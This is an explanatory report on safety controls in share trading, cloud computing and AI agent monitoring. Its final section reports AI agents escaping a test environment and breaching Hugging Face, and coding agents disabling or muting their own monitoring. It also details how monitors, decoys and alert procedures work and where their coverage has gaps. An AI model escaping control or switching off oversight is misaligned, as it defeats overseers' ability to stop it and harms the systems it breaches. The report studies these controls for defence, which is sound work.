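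The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the older American rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. They must have controls designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the whole firm. The controls must also prevent duplicate orders and orders with a clearly wrong price or size, but the rule does not mention a kill switch. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

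### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for a year when its software went wrong. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

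In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The same setting would now start the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

At 8:01 a.m., Knight's system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. The system had detected the error, but no tripwire was attached to it, so nobody was prompted to make a decision.

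At 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router's price limit did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

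Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic block enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts. Its figures were also late and inaccurate in heavy trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a hard block at $2 million would have tripped almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them.

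Knight's staff did not disconnect the router during the next 45 minutes because the firm had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped all eight servers whatever the cause, and a wrong diagnosis would then have caused only delay.

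Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15 a.m. By then, its router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not mean to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Stopping the orders left Knight still exposed to losses on those positions. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute the router had run.

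The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under the rule. Knight's compliance staff had earlier concluded that the firm met the rule's requirements, after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data produced false price quotes and cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

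### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked one field, which should have shown the total value. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which appeared to match the intended sale.

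Two British regulators investigated, and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final confirmation box then showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

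| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion, plus $1.4 billion sold |

The trader noticed something wrong at 9:07, while looking at a different screen, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

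Less than 1% of the $189 billion was sold in nearly 14 minutes, partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the day. The algorithm worked as a rate limit, though nobody had meant it as a safety device. The automatic suspensions further reduced the amount sold.

The staff whose job was to catch such errors did not stop this one. The usual monitoring staff were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

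### A block or a warning

The Citigroup basket is unusual because the same mistake triggered both hard blocks and soft warnings. The hard blocks stopped every order that reached them, while the soft warnings stopped none. The trader dismissed all 646 warnings with one click, so they reflect one decision rather than 646 separate failures.

Other traders would probably often do the same. A warning appeared before a smaller trading error at Citigroup in November 2020, and the trader involved said such boxes came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see frequent false alarms learn to click through them. A dismissible warning also relies on the person who has just made the mistake to catch it, and that person probably still believes the order is right.

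The hard blocks also had a weakness, because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, so 349 orders just below it could have totaled almost $698 billion. A limit on the total value of the basket would have blocked every order in it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by the day of the incident it was set at $4 billion. That was nearly 70 times the value of the intended trade, so it would have left plenty of room for ordinary business. Citigroup gave the London desk the same limit 11 days after the incident.

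Hard blocks can delay very large orders that are genuine, sometimes at a bad moment. RTS 6 therefore lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, provided that risk management staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. This means that someone who did not make the original mistake has a chance to catch it. For an order as large as Citigroup's, that check justifies a few minutes' delay.

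### How well the controls work

Regulators publish cases in which controls failed, and firms have little reason to publicise the orders their limits block every day. We can therefore learn from the published cases how controls fail, but not how often they work.

Limits are often too loose. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. Staff raised this to 15% in March 2020, when COVID-19 made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident. On another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised the limit. People subject to a limit should not be able to change it on their own.

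More recent cases look similar. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker whose price control allowed a 5% gap on shares above $50, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. The control also did not cover orders that clients amended electronically, so a client could enter an acceptable order and then change it to a bad one. The firm had no system for reviewing traders' decisions to override warnings. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* reports that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that another firm had limits that appeared too high and no record of why it had chosen them.

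Controls that depend on staff can be too slow even when staff do their job. In July 2026 Hong Kong's securities regulator fined the broker Bright Smart HK$2.8 million over wash trades, which make a share look actively traded without changing who really owns it. According to The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures*, in March 2024 the firm introduced a way to intercept these trades, but staff had to block them by hand and did so only after a second instance. The firm counted all of an account's wash trades in one day as a single instance, so a client could make any number on the first day without being blocked.

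The most worrying failures are those that trigger no alert. According to the PRA, Citigroup's software began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock in May 2021. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the parent order by 2:45, after the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. Generating that many at a steady 600 a second takes almost half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off some checks that duplicated others. A bug had also switched off the control against duplicate orders, along with checks on price and volume. Staff monitoring the system received no alert because the control that should have sent it was off.

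British regulators continue to find such gaps. The FCA reviewed 10 firms that trade with their own money against RTS 6, according to GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*. Most understood their obligations, but compliance varied considerably even after allowing for differences in size and complexity, according to CMS's *FCA* summary. In November 2026, the FCA told large banks to strengthen their controls after failures had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

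RTS 6 requires firms to test every year whether their systems and controls can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. But a heavy load of ordinary orders would not reveal that someone had switched off a control. To detect that, a firm has to test the whole chain of systems with orders that the control should block. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time.

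## Rate limits, circuit breakers and off switches in cloud computing

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out servers, storage and software over the internet. Most of the requests they receive come from other programs, which usually resend requests that fail. A fault can therefore increase the load on a service that is already failing. Cloud engineers use rate limits, circuit breakers and off switches to contain such faults, but these are also software and sometimes cause outages themselves.

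### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r new ones a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the service delays or rejects any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. In any period of t seconds, the bucket starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more, so the number of requests that pass, N, has a firm limit:

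N ≤ b + rt.

If r is 10 and b is 100, a customer's program that has been idle for a while can send 100 requests at once, but after that only 10 a second get through. At most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests pass in a minute, however many the program sends.

A simpler limit of 600 requests per clock minute allows the same average rate but also allows larger bursts. A program could send 600 requests just before the minute ends and another 600 just after, so 1,200 would pass within two seconds, compared with 120 under the token bucket.

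Suppose a rate limiter allows a burst of b = 100 requests, plus r = 10 requests per second. If a program runs out of control and its operator takes T seconds to stop it, at most b + rT requests pass. That is 18,100 requests if the operator takes 30 minutes, nearly all of them due to r, and 150 if the operator takes five seconds, most of them due to b. A low r therefore limits the damage when detection is slow, but protecting against a sudden burst also requires a low b.

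The limit applies to each bucket separately. If a service runs on 50 servers, each with its own bucket, a customer whose requests reach all of them gets 50 times the allowance. The provider can split the allowance between the servers, but a customer whose requests all land on one server is then cut off too early. The servers can instead share one count, but this delays every request and adds another component that can fail.

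### A circuit breaker with three states

A token bucket counts requests without checking whether they succeed. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, first published in 2007, popularised a software circuit breaker that does check. It runs inside the program that makes the calls and has three states. The states are named after those of an electrical circuit, so "closed" means calls can go through.

- **Closed:** Calls go through and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens.
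- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the other service. After a set timeout it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the timeout restarts.

An online shop might have 100 workers, programs that each serve one customer at a time. Eight customers a second try to pay, but the payment service has stopped responding, and each call to it times out after ten seconds. At any moment 80 workers are waiting on those calls, which leaves only 20 for customers who want to browse.

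With a breaker that opens after five failures in a row, the first call still fails after ten seconds, but the breaker opens half a second later. Within another ten seconds all the stuck workers are free, and anyone who tries to pay gets an immediate error message. If the breaker's timeout is 30 seconds, the payment service receives one trial call every 40 seconds instead of eight a second, which gives it a chance to recover.

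The timeout can also block sales after the payment service has recovered. If the service recovers just after a trial call fails, the shop turns away about 240 customers over the next 30 seconds. A shorter timeout would lose fewer sales but send more calls to a service that may not have recovered.

False trips are likely when only part of a service fails. If one of the payment service's five databases is down, 20% of calls fail. A breaker set to open at a 10% failure rate would then block all calls, including the 80% that would have worked.

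When a payment service used by a thousand shops fails, the shops' circuit breakers open, test the service and close at about the same time, so all the traffic returns at once. Adding a random amount to each breaker's timeout makes the traffic return more gradually.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named a kind of breakdown that had long confused engineers. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a burst of traffic overloads a system, and something else sustains the overload after the trigger has gone. Most often this is a retry storm, in which programs keep resending failed requests.

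Slides by Charapko (2024), one of Bronson's co-authors, describe a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Each client resends a request once if no answer comes in time. When a short burst of traffic overloads the service, nearly every request times out and is resent, which raises the normal load of 750 requests a second to about 1,500. The load stays at that level after the burst ends, so the service remains overloaded.

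Fewer than 1,000 of those 1,500 will succeed, because requests wait in a queue that soon grows so long that clients give up before the server reaches their requests. The server then works at full capacity on requests that clients have already abandoned.

In general, if each failing request leads to k attempts, a normal load L grows to kL. A service with capacity C can recover by itself only if kL is less than C, or

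L < C / k.

With two attempts the limit is 500 requests a second, which matches the safe level in Charapko's slides. With four attempts it is 250, a quarter of what the service can handle. Few companies would pay for servers that sit three-quarters idle, so most knowingly run above the safe level.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give another example of this choice. A database can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that deals with 90% of requests. The system can now serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails at that rate, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

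Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and about 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as faulty updates. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. These counts rest partly on judgement, because many of the reports were vague about what had kept the overload going.

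Brooker (2021) agreed that the problem deserves more attention but thought that Bronson and colleagues overstated its novelty, since similar failures are well known in control engineering and health care. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) disagree more deeply about the cause, arguing that overload is only a symptom. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30, with clients resending anything unanswered every four steps. Some surges passed harmlessly, but after a worse one the backlog grew without end, even once traffic had returned to normal, because the server was wasting its capacity on retries of requests it had already served.

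Two changes prevented the failure in their analysis. One was exponential backoff, in which clients wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. The other was serving original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting. Capping the number of retries alone was not enough. The model has only one server and one kind of request, so a real service may need more than either change.

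### Throttling and restarting

Restarting an overloaded server empties its queue but doesn't stop clients from sending requests. In the example above, 225,000 requests arrive during a five-minute restart. If a fifth of those clients are still trying when the server returns, it immediately has 45,000 requests to process, which takes 45 seconds. If clients give up after ten seconds, most of those requests time out and the retries overload the server again.

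Throttling breaks the cycle. Suppose the operator admits 400 requests a second and rejects the rest. Clients whose requests are admitted get answers in time and stop resending. The others try again, but rejecting a request takes far less work than serving it. Once the queue is short, the operator can raise the limit in steps to the full 1,000. That leaves 250 requests a second to spare after normal traffic, enough to clear the 45,000 waiting requests in three minutes.

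Operators cut load directly, by throttling or other means, in over 55% of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied. They also restarted servers in several outages, usually alongside other measures. A restart was the only remedy listed for a Microsoft Azure database outage in July 2020, so restarting alone can work, presumably when few clients are waiting to return.

A token bucket can also prevent a retry storm. Each successful request adds a tenth of a token to the client's bucket, and each retry uses a whole token. In the long run, retries add at most 10% to the load, so the 750 requests a second become at most 825, well within capacity. When almost all requests are failing, clients run out of tokens and stop retrying.

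### Three outages in 2025

Google, AWS and Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, each published a detailed account of a major outage in 2025. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced Google's account in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The others are AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and a post by Cloudflare (2025). The table gives times from the start of each fault. The companies did not record when they decided to act, so the nearest available time is when engineers found the cause.

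| Fault | Detected | Cause found | Main action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June | Within 2 min | Within 10 min | Off switch in place everywhere within 40 min | From about 40 min, but up to 2 h 40 min in one region |
| AWS database address, 19 October | Almost at once | 50 min | Address restored by hand after 2 h 37 min | 2 h 52 min |
| AWS server launches, 20 October | Not stated | Not stated | Throttling and restarts after 1 h 49 min | 11 h 25 min |
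| AWS load balancers, 20 October | 1 h 22 min | Not stated | Automatic failover turned off after 4 h 6 min | Soon after the action |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | 3 min | Shortly after the start | Change reversed after 24 min | 25 min |

### Google's red button

A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. In May 2025 Google added a quota check that crashed the program if it read a blank field. This caused no crashes until 12 June, when a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

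The engineers who wrote the new check had also built a "red button" that turned off only that check. This let Google stop the crashes without first correcting the program or switching off all of Service Control. Engineers still needed about 25 minutes to prepare the change and up to 15 more to send it to every region.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. They had no randomised exponential backoff to spread out their attempts. Engineers had to throttle the restarts by hand and send some of the traffic to other databases, so that region took up to two hours longer to recover. The red button removed the original fault but could not control the surge of restarts. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such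 backoff is difficult to test because a system rarely runs in the state that would need it.

The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too, which shows why an alarm should not depend on the system it monitors.

Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks. This is reasonable for quota checks, since the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for a while. Failing open would be dangerous for access checks, because people could see data they aren't allowed to see.

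### Amazon's chain of failures

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. One AWS program wrote plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program applied them. Each copy checked only once, before it started applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the current one.

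That night one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it wrote its plan, a second copy had installed a much newer one, so the old plan replaced the new one. The second copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automation could not repair the empty record, and engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m. AWS later turned off both programs worldwide until it could fix them.

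The outage continued after AWS fixed the original cause by restoring the addresses. AWS manages its physical servers through short-term leases, which had been expiring while DynamoDB was unreachable. At 2:25 a.m. the management system tried to renew a huge number of them at once. Renewing them took so long that leases timed out before the system finished, which added more work to the queue. The system made no progress, and customers could not launch new servers.

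AWS had no procedure for this situation. After several fixes failed, engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines. By 5:28 all the leases were back. AWS says the restarts helped by clearing the queues. Nobody can tell whether either measure alone would have been enough, because both began together.

The throttle kept many customers from launching servers. Engineers began to relax it at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m. AWS was more selective with Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, throttling jobs that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer could go through.

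A third problem came from a safety mechanism in the load balancers, which spread requests across servers. An automatic health check removes any server that does not respond. The new servers were going into use before their network settings arrived, so they failed one check, passed the next and kept moving in and out of service. This extra activity slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took healthy servers out of use. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a metastable failure with a similar pattern at a gaming company, where the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell.

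Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the automatic failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy servers back. AWS now plans to add a rate limit to this safety mechanism, capping how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. But in a real failure, the cap may keep some dead servers in use.

The AWS support site was designed to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. That night the system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass did not work as intended, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. A three-state circuit breaker that counts only failed calls has the same weakness.

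### Cloudflare's kill switch

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in a popular web-programming tool. They needed to examine larger requests, which an internal testing tool could not handle. Nobody needed the testing tool at the time, so the engineers turned off its test rules with a kill switch designed to disable faulty firewall rules.

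The kill switch had worked several times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure. But the rule they disabled had an "execute" action, which ran another set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The software skipped the rule correctly, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. There were none, and the error made every request to the affected websites fail. Those sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

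The speed of the kill switch mattered more than any other design feature. Cloudflare was introducing the larger size limit gradually, but the kill switch used a separate system that sent changes to every server within seconds. The same system helped end the outage, because the reversal reached the whole network in about a minute. Most of the 25 minutes passed between the first alerts and the reversal.

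A kill switch has to be fast in an emergency, but Cloudflare was only turning off a tool it did not need, so it could have tried the change on a few servers first. That would probably have revealed the error. Cloudflare could also have tested the switch on every type of rule beforehand. The faulty code had gone unnoticed for years, and the company's newer software, written in a stricter programming language, did not have the fault.

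Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports kill switches, arguing that engineers need many ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. It adds that every reliability feature makes a system more complicated and so creates new ways for it to fail.

### Two outages in 2026

In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented the December outage, including safer ways to change settings. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand on request. The company considered this risky and, as part of the same programme, had tried to automate the removals, which led to an outage on 20 February 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026).

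The outage at a data centre in Google's London region on 20 October 2026 began when a controller failed to start the diesel generators automatically. One of the site's two main power lines was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other at 6:53 a.m. Google Cloud (2026) found that the controller measured voltage on the supply side of the disconnected line, where there was still power, so it never sent the start signal. A backup controller with the same program and sensors failed in the same way. The controller also blocked staff when they tried to switch to a standby supply remotely.

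The batteries ran out at about 7:00. Nine minutes later, automatic failover began moving work to neighbouring data centres. The sudden demand overloaded them, so a local power cut caused errors across the region. Engineers diverted traffic from the site that had lost power and gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity.

Power returned to the data halls at 8:20, but this time Google brought services back slowly. Many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed checking, and engineers held back any service that would have made that work harder. They began letting traffic in gradually at 11:45, and by 1:08 p.m. 99.5% of customers' virtual machines were running. The slow restart lengthened the outage for some customers, but Google chose it to avoid losing their data.

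## Alarms that detect AI misbehaviour in time to act

Alarms in cloud computing mostly detect failures, such as errors, timeouts and crashed servers. An AI agent can do serious harm without causing any of these. If it emails a customer database to the wrong person, every program involved works as designed. Perez calls the evidence that justifies a stop an "epistemic trigger". Anyone can see when an escalator needs to be stopped, but for an AI agent someone has to decide in advance what to look for.

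### What can set off an alarm

The simplest tripwires count things. A company might raise an alarm when an agent spends more than $50 on a task, deletes more than 20 files or starts more than five copies of itself. Counts are easy to collect, but a lot of harm can happen before they reach the limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, heavy activity by agents had already taken down an internal software store on 4 July, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until the next day.

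Unusual use of credentials can reveal harm that takes only a few actions. An agent that summarises documents does not need to create an administrator account, so even one attempt is suspicious. On 19 July, unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems set off the alert that led staff to stop the agents.

Network traffic is another signal, because an agent that breaks out or steals data usually has to contact a machine it shouldn't. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this decision among several missed warnings.

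A decoy is a file, password or account that no legitimate task would touch. If a company leaves a fake administrator password in an unused folder, an agent that tries to log in with it is almost certainly misbehaving. OpenAI said in August that it was adding "deception-based tripwires", presumably decoys of this kind. A decoy can't detect harm that doesn't involve it, and an agent assigned to find exposed passwords may set it off innocently.

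A second AI model can read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This can catch harm that nobody thought to count, such as a plan to tamper with test results. But the second model costs money to run and makes mistakes. A cheaper option is an activation probe, a small program that looks for suspicious patterns in the numbers inside a model as the model produces each piece of text.

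### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions with an agent is harmful. An alarm catches 95% of the harmful sessions and also goes off in 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, 100 are harmful and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off in 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or about 1 in 106. Better detection barely helps, since an alarm that caught all 100 harmful sessions would still be right less than 1% of the time. Only fewer false alarms make a large difference.

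| Alarm (hypothetical) | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Real alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks, both must agree | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Decoy password | 20% | 0.0001% | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The decoy misses four out of five harmful sessions, but it is the only one of the three that a company could trust to shut down something important by itself. The figures for two checks hold only if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that read the same text will often misjudge the same sessions, so a better pair would be a model that reads the reasoning and a tool that examines network records.

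Whether an alarm should trigger an automatic halt depends on what the halt costs. With one check, halting is worthwhile only if a missed harmful session costs more than about 105 times as much as a false halt. If pausing a single session costs $5, an automatic pause makes sense when a harmful session would do more than about $530 of damage. If shutting down all of a company's agents costs $500,000, the same alarm justifies a shutdown only to prevent more than about $53 million of damage.

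Having people review all 10,094 alarms in the first row would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. A company with a million sessions a day would need 105 people working eight-hour shifts, and the flagged agents would keep running until someone reviewed them. It is better to pause each flagged session automatically, use a second check to clear most of the false alarms, and send the rest to a person.

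Checking an agent at every step makes false alarms more common. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless session with 50 steps has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Alarms are more often right in settings where harm is more common. In a hacking test where 1 session in 10 goes wrong, 91% of the alarms from the single check would be real. Automatic halts are therefore easier to justify in risky tests than in everyday office work.

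### Predicting a violation before it happens

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to predict violations in which each step looks harmless by itself. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers then used recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step. An agent at "mild" had a 13% chance of going straight to "violated", a 74% chance of staying where it was, and a 13% chance of rising to "elevated", where the chance of a violation was 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps was therefore

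0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 24%.

The chance rises to 46% over five steps. The monitor calculates this separately for each type of task and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

The researchers ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks. In the 72 runs they kept for testing, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A second AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

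These results are less impressive than they look, because the monitor may owe most of its accuracy to knowing the type of task. All the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of the runs in system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The labels are also doubtful, because largely the same rules were used to define violations, and those rules could not detect whether an agent had removed private details before sending an email.

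More than half the test runs contained a violation. If only 1 session in 10,000 did, about 1 in 1,250 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. If each step takes ten seconds, the warning of 3.7 steps lasts 37 seconds, which is enough for an automatic pause but not for a person to investigate.

Other monitors have lower false-alarm rates. *AgentForesight* (2026), a study of a model that audits teams of agents, found false alarms in 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%. Three of the four came in maths problems where an agent briefly reached a wrong answer and then corrected itself. But 169 runs are far too few to test an alarm for rare harms. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

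Waiting for an agent to correct itself would prevent some false alarms but use up warning time. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports a related trade-off, in which training the monitor to look further ahead made its alarms earlier but sometimes made it miss more failures. The four older methods in the comparison mostly raised alarms just before the run ended, too late to prevent much.

An alarm that works well in one setting may fail in another. *CURA* (2026) presents alarms for agents that operate a computer, with a threshold certified to keep false alarms to 10%, but the rate tripled in new conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a robot monitor that keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, its false-alarm rate was 8–9%, but it rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed at once. A company that gives its agents a new model or new tasks should therefore retest its alarms.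 Both studies concern agents that fail at their tasks by accident, and *CURA*'s detection rates may not hold for agents that try to avoid detection.

### OpenAI's alarm procedure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced wider monitoring of the company's models on 18 August 2026. The technical report, published eight days later, describes how staff should respond to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

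The procedure makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. In June, OpenAI's staff could let the hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to show that it was false before continuing, which they could not have done because the alert was correct.

The two half-hours still add up to an hour, enough time for 378,000 actions in the earlier doubling example. Pausing before investigating would prevent most of them. OpenAI presumably lets the activity continue because its training runs are expensive to interrupt, but that reason is weaker for a single test session.

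The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At first it covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the newer Astra model.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four layers of checks the company had by late October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how they fit together. Activation probes flag anything that might be a problem, but raise many false alarms. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases. For sensitive work, a last automated check compares the agent's transcript with network records before alerting a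 person. This is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, because the resource-intensive checks examine only a small share of the traffic.

OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, to estimate how much harmful traffic the probes miss. If the sample contains 3 harmful cases, the probes have probably missed about 60. The most sensitive traffic, from frontier training and from the company's own use of its coding agent Codex, goes straight to the reviewing model. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

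Coverage still has gaps. At OpenAI, alerts outside frontier training reach people only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found. At Anthropic, monitors read transcripts only after the work is done, too late to stop a harmful session, and for some of the traffic they sample only 0.2%.

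An alarm also has to stay on. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases in which agents doing ordinary work disabled or muted monitoring. Neither case received the severity rating that triggers an immediate page to staff.

### Would the alarm have prevented the July breach?

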